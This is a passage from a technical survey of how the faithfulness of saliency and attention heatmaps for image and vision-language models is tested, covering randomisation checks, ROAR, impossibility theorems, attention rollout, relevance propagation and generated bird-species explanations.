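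A method that fails the test can't be faithful on the images where it fails. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A program could pass by using the weights to seed a random number generator and printing the resulting noise as a heatmap. Its maps would change completely at every step, but they would be useless as explanations. A method could also pass by marking the crate for the trained network and the sky for the random one, even if the trained network relied on the yellow lines.

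Some researchers still overlook this limit. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new image classifier and finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomising the weights. It concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which the test can't establish.

### Replies to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Guided Backpropagation failed the test largely because of the images used. Each image in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained network marks the digit, and an untrained network may also respond mostly to the digit, so similar maps for the two networks don't show that the method is faulty.

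They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to identify the altered images. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph determined the label. Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks on these tasks. In the photograph task, its map for the trained network marked the photograph that determined the label.

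The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation doesn't ignore the weights altogether. This finding doesn't help a user whose images look like ImageNet photographs, with one object in the centre, because the user still can't tell a trained network from a random one by looking at the map. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that a carefully run test may be too weak to separate the existing methods, since both methods they tried pass it.

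Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, describe a conflict between randomisation tests and tests that alter the image. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on this measure, although it does worse than both under randomisation. They give two reasons for the conflict.

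One is the similarity index. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the index reports a large change. Noisy maps therefore get the best scores, and gradients in deep networks are noisy.

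The other reason is that randomising the upper layers doesn't destroy everything below them. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no upper layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that a group of small activations outweighs a group of large ones under random weights. If the groups are equally numerous and the large activations are ten times the size, the limit is about 3 percent. Some networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When the researchers randomised single layers of ResNet-34, one such network, its 1,000 class scores stayed correlated with their old values, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

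Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, never to rank the methods that pass. They suggest measuring change only on features the network responds to and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, but concede that such changes to the test are hard to define formally or have to be fitted to each architecture. Their blurring experiment doesn't rule out that Guided Backpropagation acts like an edge detector, because an edge detector could also do well on it if the object has sharp outlines and the network uses the object.

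### A shift that leaves the network's answers alone

A map can also fail by changing when the network's behaviour hasn't. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to compensate. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3 percent, so a heatmap method should give the same map for both.

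A neuron with a weight of 2, a constant of 0 and an input of 0.5 has a total of 2 × 0.5 = 1. After the shift, the input is −0.5 and the constant is 2, so the total is still 1. The gradient is 2 in both cases. But some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives 1 before the shift and −1 after it. These methods show the same pixel supporting the output before the shift and opposing it afterward, although only the numbering of grey levels has changed.

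Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input did not. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when its reference image was black, but not when the reference was fixed at zero, because zero stands for white after the shift. Even with the black reference, the maps differed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the input by a pattern of checkered boxes instead of a constant, which made the boxes appear in the heatmap.

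Guided Backpropagation passes this test but fails the randomisation test. These results are consistent, because a method that barely responds to the weights won't respond to a change of encoding either. Grad-CAM should also pass, because both networks compute the same feature maps. The result for RISE would depend on the code, because multiplying the shifted pixels by a mask of zeros would make the hidden regions white instead of black.

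### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of missing evidence from that of unfamiliar images with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
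3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A good heatmap has removed the useful evidence, so accuracy should be low.

Using three datasets, Hooker and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks for every combination of method and percentage of pixels removed. They also removed random pixels and pixels chosen by an edge detector, since any explanation of the model should beat both. The table gives accuracy in percent after removing 90 percent of the pixels.

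| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet (76.68 intact) | Birdsnap, bird species (66.65 intact) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 |

The random row shows why retraining matters. With 90 percent of the pixels removed at random, a network trained on intact ImageNet photographs scores 0.5 percent, but one retrained on the altered images scores 63.53 percent. Most of the drop in an ordinary deletion test that removes this many pixels therefore occurs because the altered images are unlike the training photographs.

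The three basic methods did worse than random removal. The two methods at the bottom of the table, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both improved the results, but averaging the gradients without squaring them, as the original SmoothGrad does, brought no similar gain.

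But ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which may use evidence that the original ignored. If both the yellow lines and the crate predict "loading", and the original network used only the lines, a faithful map would highlight the lines and ROAR would remove them. The retrained network would learn to use the crate, its accuracy would hardly fall, and the map would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant evidence has gone, so they measured it after removing several different percentages of the pixels.

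A map's ROAR score also depends on how its highlighted pixels are arranged. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs without using a model. Removing half the pixels at scattered random positions left a retrained network with 70.99 percent accuracy, while removing half the image as one randomly placed rectangle left 28.15 percent. A retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but not a large hole.

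In work presented in 2026, Song and colleagues blurred existing heatmaps before running the ROAR test. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't make a map more faithful, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant meant to remove some of ROAR's confounding factors.

This makes Grad-CAM's good ROAR results hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. The paper attributes this to Grad-CAM's smooth maps, and smoothing its own maps closed the gap. The same bias may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues saw removing whole objects. It doesn't explain why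 the basic methods did worse than random pixels, which are as scattered as possible. Redundancy may be part of the reason, and a retrained network could also learn from the outline that the removed pixels leave behind.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on a family of complete and linear methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features. A method is complete if its importance values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

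A complete method can still give a poor explanation, because completeness ties the values to the baseline, which may be far from the input. For example, suppose models f and g each have a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output of f rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and keeps rising. The output of g also starts at 0, but rises to 2 halfway and then falls, passing through 1 at the input. Any complete method gives the feature a value of 1 in both models, since that is the total change in output from the baseline. Yet a small increase in the feature raises the output of f and lowers the output of g.

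The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone uses the importance value of a feature to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For every complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

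A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule based on the importance value can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem requires only that the class of possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, and neural networks meet this condition. For small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient always gives the right answer.

The guarantee covers the worst case over all models, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with ten networks each. They varied one feature at a time and checked whether the importance values showed which direction of change raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but not on images. The image experiment treated single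 pixels as features, however, so it is weak evidence about maps that mark whole regions.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to Grad-CAM or RISE, because their values don't add up as completeness requires. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For the truck photograph, that would mean repainting the yellow lines in several ways and recording the model's answer each time.

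*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, that no ranking of feature importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The four-line proof, which was also checked by computer, starts from the fact that equally good models can rank the same features differently. The result is relevant to heatmaps because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated. Two networks with the same accuracy may use different parts of the truck, in which case a single heatmap for both would misrepresent at least one of them.

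### Agreement with human attention

Comparing a heatmap with the regions people use is a separate test, because a faithful heatmap shows the regions the model relies on, which may be different.

Before the XAI program began, Das and colleagues (2016) collected the dataset usually used to compare models' heatmaps with human attention, VQA-HAT (Human ATtention). In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, they showed people a question with a blurred image and let them sharpen the regions they needed to answer it. They compared these regions with the attention maps of VQA models and found that the maps did not seem to highlight the same regions. Selvaraju and colleagues used the same data to compare Grad-CAM's maps with human attention.

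With XAI funding, the Raytheon BBN team used such records to train models. In the team's 2021 retrospective, *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, Ferguson, Batra and colleagues describe HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning). HINT computes the importance of each image region from gradients, much as Grad-CAM does, and adjusts the model's weights so that these importance values match the human attention map more closely.

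Ferguson and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a version of a standard VQA dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test questions, so a model that answers from the wording alone does badly. With human attention maps for only 6 percent of the training data, HINT reached 46.73 percent accuracy, compared with 41.17 percent for the best earlier method built on the same network. They credit the gain to "more robust visual grounding", meaning that the model relied more on the right parts of the image.

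Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan had already tested that explanation in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (2020). They trained models in the same way but replaced the human maps with irrelevant or random regions, and accuracy rose by a similar amount. They conclude that the extra training goal works as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here it keeps the model from learning which answers usually follow which questions, and anything that does this improves accuracy on VQA-CP. A simpler constraint that used no human maps did almost as well.

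If training with random regions raises accuracy as much as training with the regions people marked, the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model learned to rely on the marked regions. It might still have done so, but showing that would require covering those regions and checking whether the model's answers change more than those of a model trained with random regions.

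## Heatmaps for vision transformers and image-and-text transformers

Transformers, already the standard networks for text, began to displace convolutional networks in image tasks around 2020. A transformer has no convolutional feature maps for Grad-CAM to use, but it computes attention weights in every layer, and researchers commonly displayed those weights as heatmaps. The main studies that questioned this practice and the main methods that replaced it came from outside the XAI program. Their funders included the US Army Research Office, the Dutch research council and the European Research Council.

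### From patches to tokens

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. The network adds a classification token, which belongs to no patch. After the last layer, it computes the class scores from this token alone.

In every layer, each token collects information from the others. The layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Token i gives token j a large weight when i's query matches j's key:

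A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. Row i of A holds the weights that token i gives to all tokens, including itself, and these weights add up to 1. Row i of O is the sum of the values, weighted by row i of A. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values.

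A residual connection then adds the token's old vector to the collected information, so the old content also passes forward unchanged. Finally, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately.

The usual attention map is the classification token's row of A in the last layer, averaged over the heads and laid out as a grid. It doesn't show which patch mattered, partly because the weights apply to tokens that have already exchanged information. In the photograph of the two trucks, the token that started as the crate may hold mostly information about the yellow lines by the last layer. The map also leaves out the values, so a token with a large weight and a value near zero looks important but contributes almost nothing. The map is also the same whichever class the user asks about.

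In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured the effect of this mixing in a six-layer text transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the classification token's attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

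### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on text had already disagreed about what attention weights explain. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text, give each word one attention weight and classify the weighted sum. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output.

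Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients. In a recurrent network, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 for film reviews and 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 for both. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers the correlation because its state at one word also contains information about the others.

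They then changed only the attention weights in the trained network. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights almost as different as the measure allows. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitutes emphasised "was", but the network's score was the same. The main exception was hospital notes from patients with diabetes, where a few words provide the evidence and changing the weights did change the output.

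Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. A network computes its weights with parameters trained alongside everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen substitutes separately for each text, and no trained network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

- They trained networks with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On two news tasks, performance barely fell, so changing the weights there says little about attention as an explanation.
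- They trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For notes from patients without diabetes, they varied considerably.
- They gave the recurrent network's weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context.
- They trained complete new networks to reproduce the original outputs with attention weights as different as possible. These adversarial networks matched the originals' performance, but their weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's substitutes.

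The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification performance on which 1 is perfect.

| Task | Recurrent, learned weights | Recurrent, equal weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, recurrent network's weights | Simple, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
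| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On three of the four tasks, the learned weights helped the simple model much more than the adversarial ones did, so learned weights tend to pick out informative words. But such words would help a simple model whatever their source, so this result is evidence more about the task than about what the recurrent network relied on. Jain and Wallace's substitutions are more relevant to faithfulness because they changed only the attention weights in a single network, whose output was then measured. They have a weakness similar to that of masked images, since the network may never produce such weights itself. The adversarial weights come from different networks, and they could be faithful for those networks without making the original weights unfaithful.

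Both papers accept that very different attention weights can lead to the same output, but they disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as one possible explanation, which may be enough if the aim is plausibility, but they warn researchers not to treat it as the only faithful one.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone would use attention to get faithful importance values, when gradients and similar methods exist for that purpose. Even when attention weights agree with such measures, they may not be enough for users. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention maps increased people's trust and reliance, using only tasks where attention weights correlate well with feature importance. They still concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. However, increased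 trust is a questionable goal, because a good explanation of a bad model should reduce trust.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema kept the attention weights but traced them back to the input. Attention rollout treats each weight as the share of information that one token takes from another. For each layer, it averages the weights W over the heads and mixes them equally with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection:

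A = 0.5W + 0.5I

It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

Rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

The table shows an example with two tokens and two layers.

| | Attention weights for tokens 1 and 2 | After mixing with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, token 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, token 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Layer 2, token 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Layer 2, token 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 |

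In the last layer alone, token 1 gives a weight of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to token 2. Rollout gives input token 1 a share of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 and input token 2 a share of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. The order reverses because the residual connections preserve much of token 1's content, and because token 2 already contains some of token 1's content.

The equal mix is an assumption, and in a real network the old vector may be much larger than what attention adds to it. If attention contributed a tenth of the mix in each layer, the shares in this example would be about 0.90 and 0.10.

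Attention flow treats the same mixed weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and calculates the largest flow from a token in the last layer to each input token. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. In the example, input token 1 can receive 0.6 by one path and 0.2 by the other, for a total of 0.8. Input token 2 can receive 0.1 and 0.4, for a total of 0.5. The totals don't add up to 1 because each is calculated as if the whole network were available to that input token alone.

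On the verb task, the last-layer correlation with the effect of blanking out words rose from 0.29 for the attention weights alone to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement was much smaller for DistilBERT, a pretrained text transformer that classified film-review sentences, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because both methods make simplifying assumptions.

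Flow is also slow to compute. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies its computing time by up to 16, compared with 4 for rollout, so later comparisons usually leave it out. Rollout is fast, but it ignores the values and the feed-forward networks, can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and produces the same map for "truck" as for "crane".

Both methods were designed for transformers in which every token can attend to every other. A generative decoder produces text one token at a time, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to such a model, large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches.

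### Relevance combined with gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the map depend on the class and on more of the network. They started from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and passes it backward. At each layer, LRP divides the relevance Rᵢ of a neuron among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

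Rⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ) Rᵢ

Here xⱼ is the value of input j and wⱼᵢ is its weight. Chefer and colleagues count only the positive contributions. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two inputs, those inputs get relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

In transformers, this rule doesn't preserve total relevance when the model multiplies attention weights by values, and it can produce enormous relevance values at residual connections. If a residual connection adds 100 and −99 to get 1, the two inputs get relevances of 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance after both operations, which gives each input in this example about 0.5.

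An earlier study, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), had used LRP to score the attention heads of a text transformer but had stopped before reaching the input. Chefer and colleagues continue to the input. For each layer, they compute

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, R is the relevance of that weight, ⊙ multiplies the two element by element, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. They then multiply the matrices as in rollout, and the classification token's row becomes the heatmap. The gradient makes the map specific to one class.

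They tested the method on ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, by masking between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels in 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The first two columns of figures give the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. The last gives the average overlap between the heatmaps and object outlines on a different set of 4,276 images.

| Method | Most relevant pixels masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines (higher is better) |
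|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Last layer's attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| LRP, last layer only | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The new method scored best on all three measures, but its lead over rollout was smaller on the masking tests than on the outline test, which doesn't measure faithfulness.

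A variant that used gradients and relevance only in the last layer scored 18.01 and 52.43 on the masking tests. Most of the improvement over plain attention therefore came from adding gradients and relevance rather than from tracing information back through the layers.

### Questions about images, and object detectors

The 2020 method covers only self-attention, in which the tokens of one sequence attend to one another. Many models for VQA also use cross-attention, in which the words of the question attend to regions of the image, or the regions to the words. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, provided rules for both. They also replaced relevance propagation with the attention weights themselves, which are much easier to obtain:

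Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

The method keeps a table of relevance for each pairing of words and image regions. The tables for words with words and regions with regions start as identity matrices, because each token contains only itself. The mixed tables start at zero. If s is the group of tokens that a layer updates and q is the other group, self-attention changes the tables as follows:

Rˢˢ ← Rˢˢ + Ā Rˢˢ

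Rˢ𐞥 ← Rˢ𐞥 + Ā Rˢ𐞥

The second of these rules passes on what a token has already learned from the other group. Suppose "trucks" has a relevance of 0.5 for the crate, and "doing" attends to "trucks" with a value of 0.4 in Ā. Then "doing" gains 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the crate. Cross-attention has its own rules:

Rˢ𐞥 ← Rˢ𐞥 + (R̄ˢˢ)ᵀ Ā R̄𐞥𐞥

Rˢˢ ← Rˢˢ + Ā R𐞥ˢ

A bar over R means that the method has subtracted the initial identity matrix, scaled each row of the remainder to sum to 1, and added the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's original content and what it has collected, an assumption much like the one in rollout.

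Chefer and colleagues applied these rules to LXMERT, a VQA transformer that receives the question and 36 image regions. The classification token belongs to the text, so its row in the word table scores the words and its row in the mixed table scores the regions. The user can see which words and which parts of the image mattered, while Grad-CAM covers only the image. But the two rows come from different rules, so comparing their values doesn't show how much of the answer came from the wording.

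The maps were tested on 10,000 questions by removing either image regions or words, starting with the most relevant. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve.

| Method | Image regions removed (lower is better) | Words removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 57.23 | 39.29 |
| Last layer's attention | 54.17 | 32.56 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 52.75 | 21.68 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 51.10 | 21.61 |

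The differences are small for image regions because LXMERT can answer many questions from the wording alone. For words, the 2020 and 2021 methods are nearly equal, as they were on ViT-Base. This supports Chefer and colleagues' conclusion that these rules don't need relevance propagation. The evidence for the scaling step is weaker. Leaving it out slightly improved the score for regions, to 50.60, but slightly worsened the result when the least relevant regions were removed first.

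The object detector DETR has an encoder that processes the image and a decoder in which each token stands for one possible object. A decoder token's row in the mixed table shows which parts of the image contributed to that detection. Chefer and colleagues turned these rows into object masks for 5,000 photographs, although DETR was trained only to draw and label boxes. The masks had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for their 2020 method, 5.6 for the last layer's attention and 0.1 for rollout.

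These scores depend on a lenient test, which counted a mask as correct if its overlap with the true outline was at least 0.2, instead of the usual 0.5, and excluded small objects. With a stricter threshold, the other methods scored only slightly better than chance, while the new method scored two to three times better than chance.

Both methods share two limits of Grad-CAM: they discard negative values, and their gradients describe only small changes, here in the attention weights.

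### Later relevance methods

Ali and colleagues extended layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers in 2022, but early implementations left out the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP in 2024, and it is now a common point of comparison. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient way to compute it. The method calculates a gradient in one backward pass, with altered rules for the attention, normalisation and nonlinear steps, then multiplies the result by the input. This multiplication may expose it to the failure that Kindermans and colleagues found in gradient times input.

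Newer methods usually beat rollout in their inventors' own tests. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) masked the 196 patches of each ImageNet photograph one by one, once starting from the least important and once from the most important, and took the difference between the areas under the two curves. Rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared methods on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in free text. On correctly answered questions from the MMStar benchmark, the deletion scores (lower is better) were 0.429 for rollout, 0.380 for AttnLRP and 0.344 for the paper's own method.

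These rankings may not hold for other networks. *HiLRP* (2026), which also proposes a new method, compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. It also found that Faithfulness Correlation, a common automatic score, was indistinguishable from noise in every combination of model and method for which it was defined.

Rollout is still used. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it because it stays close to the attention matrices the network computes, though those matrices alone don't determine the output.

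### Bright patches in the background

Attention maps from large vision transformers often contain isolated bright spots in parts of the image with little content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) links these spots to tokens with unusually large vectors. According to the summary in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), these tokens tend to arise in patches that resemble their neighbours. They hold less detail about their own patch than ordinary tokens do, but more information about the whole image. The network seems to use the tokens of redundant patches to store this information.

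The remedy was to add registers, extra tokens that correspond to no patch, where the model can store this information instead. Three kinds of vision transformer (DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2) had much cleaner attention maps when trained with registers than without them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the large vectors and editing their activations.

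A bright spot on an empty patch of sky can be a correct record of attention, because the classification token took information from that position. It doesn't show that the sky itself mattered, since the token there may have held information about the trucks. Registers make the maps easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful.

### Attention maps in vision-language models

A sharply focused attention map might also mislead users into thinking that the answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three families of small open models, LLaVA, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, and found that two measures of the map's structure had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct (0.001 and −0.012 over 3,090 examples). Yet masking the top 30 percent of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points.

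The models therefore used the patches, but the shape of the map did not predict errors, so the maps are a poor guide to when a user should trust the model. They could still be faithful, because a model can use the right region and give the wrong answer. The masking result would be stronger evidence for the maps if it were reported with the drop from masking a random 30 percent of patches.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports similar findings on the same three model families, so it adds only limited independent support. A classifier that used 11 features of the attention maps to predict whether the model was correct was right only 52 to 55 percent of the time, close to chance. A more complex classifier, fitted to a specific architecture, reached 0.725 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so attention contains some information about errors.

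*Where To Look?* (2026) measured the causal effect of individual image tokens by corrupting the image. The tokens that strongly affected the output often lay away from the object the question was about. As with the bright spots in vision transformers, a token's position may not show where its information came from. A heatmap can therefore mislead a user who looks for the reason in the part of the photograph it marks, even when the token at that position did affect the answer.

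## Written reasons for naming a bird species

A heatmap can mark a bird's head without showing whether the colour of the eye, the shape of the beak or something else mattered, whereas a sentence can name the feature. *Generating Visual Explanations* describes a network that writes such sentences for photographs of birds. The paper presents them as justifications rather than introspective explanations. Its preprint dates from March 2016, five months before DARPA briefed prospective bidders for the XAI program, although DARPA was already among the work's funders.

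### Description, definition and explanation

Suppose a classifier names the bird in a photograph as a western grebe. A description, such as "a large bird with a white neck and a black back in the water", is based only on the photograph and would fit a Laysan albatross on the water equally well. A definition is based only on the species, so it is the same for every western grebe. It would list a pointed yellow beak, a white neck and belly, and a black back, even if this photograph doesn't show the belly.

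In the paper, an explanation must name features that are visible in the photograph and help tell the species apart from others. The example for the grebe mentions a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. The red eye distinguishes it from the albatross.

### How the network writes a sentence

The classifier is a convolutional network that names the species correctly in 84 percent of test photographs. Its second-to-last layer produces 8,192 numbers that describe the image. A separate network of two stacked LSTMs writes the sentence word by word. The lower LSTM receives the previous word and passes its output to the upper one, which also receives the 8,192 image features and a vector representing the predicted species. The program then samples the next word from the probabilities it computes.

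To get the species vectors, the researchers trained another LSTM to write sentences about the images and averaged its states over the sentences for each species. The predicted species helps when the image is ambiguous. For example, a red patch near the eye could be a red eye or a red eyebrow, and one of them may be much more common in that species.

Training minimises a loss with two parts. The relevance loss is low when the network gives a high probability to each next word in a sentence that a person wrote about the image:

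L_R = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀, …, wₜ, I, C)

Here N is the number of sentences in a training batch, I is the image, C is the species and wₜ is the word at position t. (The paper omits the minus sign, which the formula needs if training is to minimise it.) A word that the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.1 adds 2.30.

A network trained only on this loss can do well with sentences that fit many species. The researchers therefore added a reward for sentences that identify the species. A text classifier reads a sentence w̃ drawn from the network, without the image, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the correct species:

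R(w̃) = p(C | w̃)

Training minimises L_R − λE[R(w̃)], where E is the average over the sentences the network might write and λ sets the weight of the reward.

Ordinary training can't use this reward directly. A small change in the weights changes the word probabilities smoothly, but the sentence already drawn either stays the same or becomes a different sentence, so the reward has no gradient. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, gets around this with an identity:

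∇E[R(w̃)] = E[R(w̃) ∇log p(w̃)]

The network samples a sentence, computes the gradient that would make that sentence more likely, and multiplies it by the reward, which is the probability a text classifier assigns to the correct species from that sentence alone. If the species is the cardinal, and the classifier gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.6 from "a red bird with black cheeks" and 0.05 from "a bird with a small beak", the gradient for the more specific sentence gets 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 times the weight. Both updates make their own sentence more likely, but the probabilities of all sentences must add up to 1, so over many samples the vague sentences become less likely.

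### Descriptions as training material

The photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species. Zeynep Akata and Bernt Schiele, who co-wrote the bird paper, had worked on an earlier project that collected five sentences for each image. The people who wrote the sentences described the bird without being asked why it belonged to its species, and some left out the most useful feature, such as the bronzed cowbird's red eyes.

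The text classifier, trained on these sentences, named the correct species for only 22 percent of the human sentences it had not seen before, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing. A sentence like "This is a white bird with grey wings" doesn't contain enough information to identify the species. Other sentences do. The classifier gave "red-winged blackbird" a score of 0.99 for a sentence about a mostly black bird with a little red and yellow in its wing.

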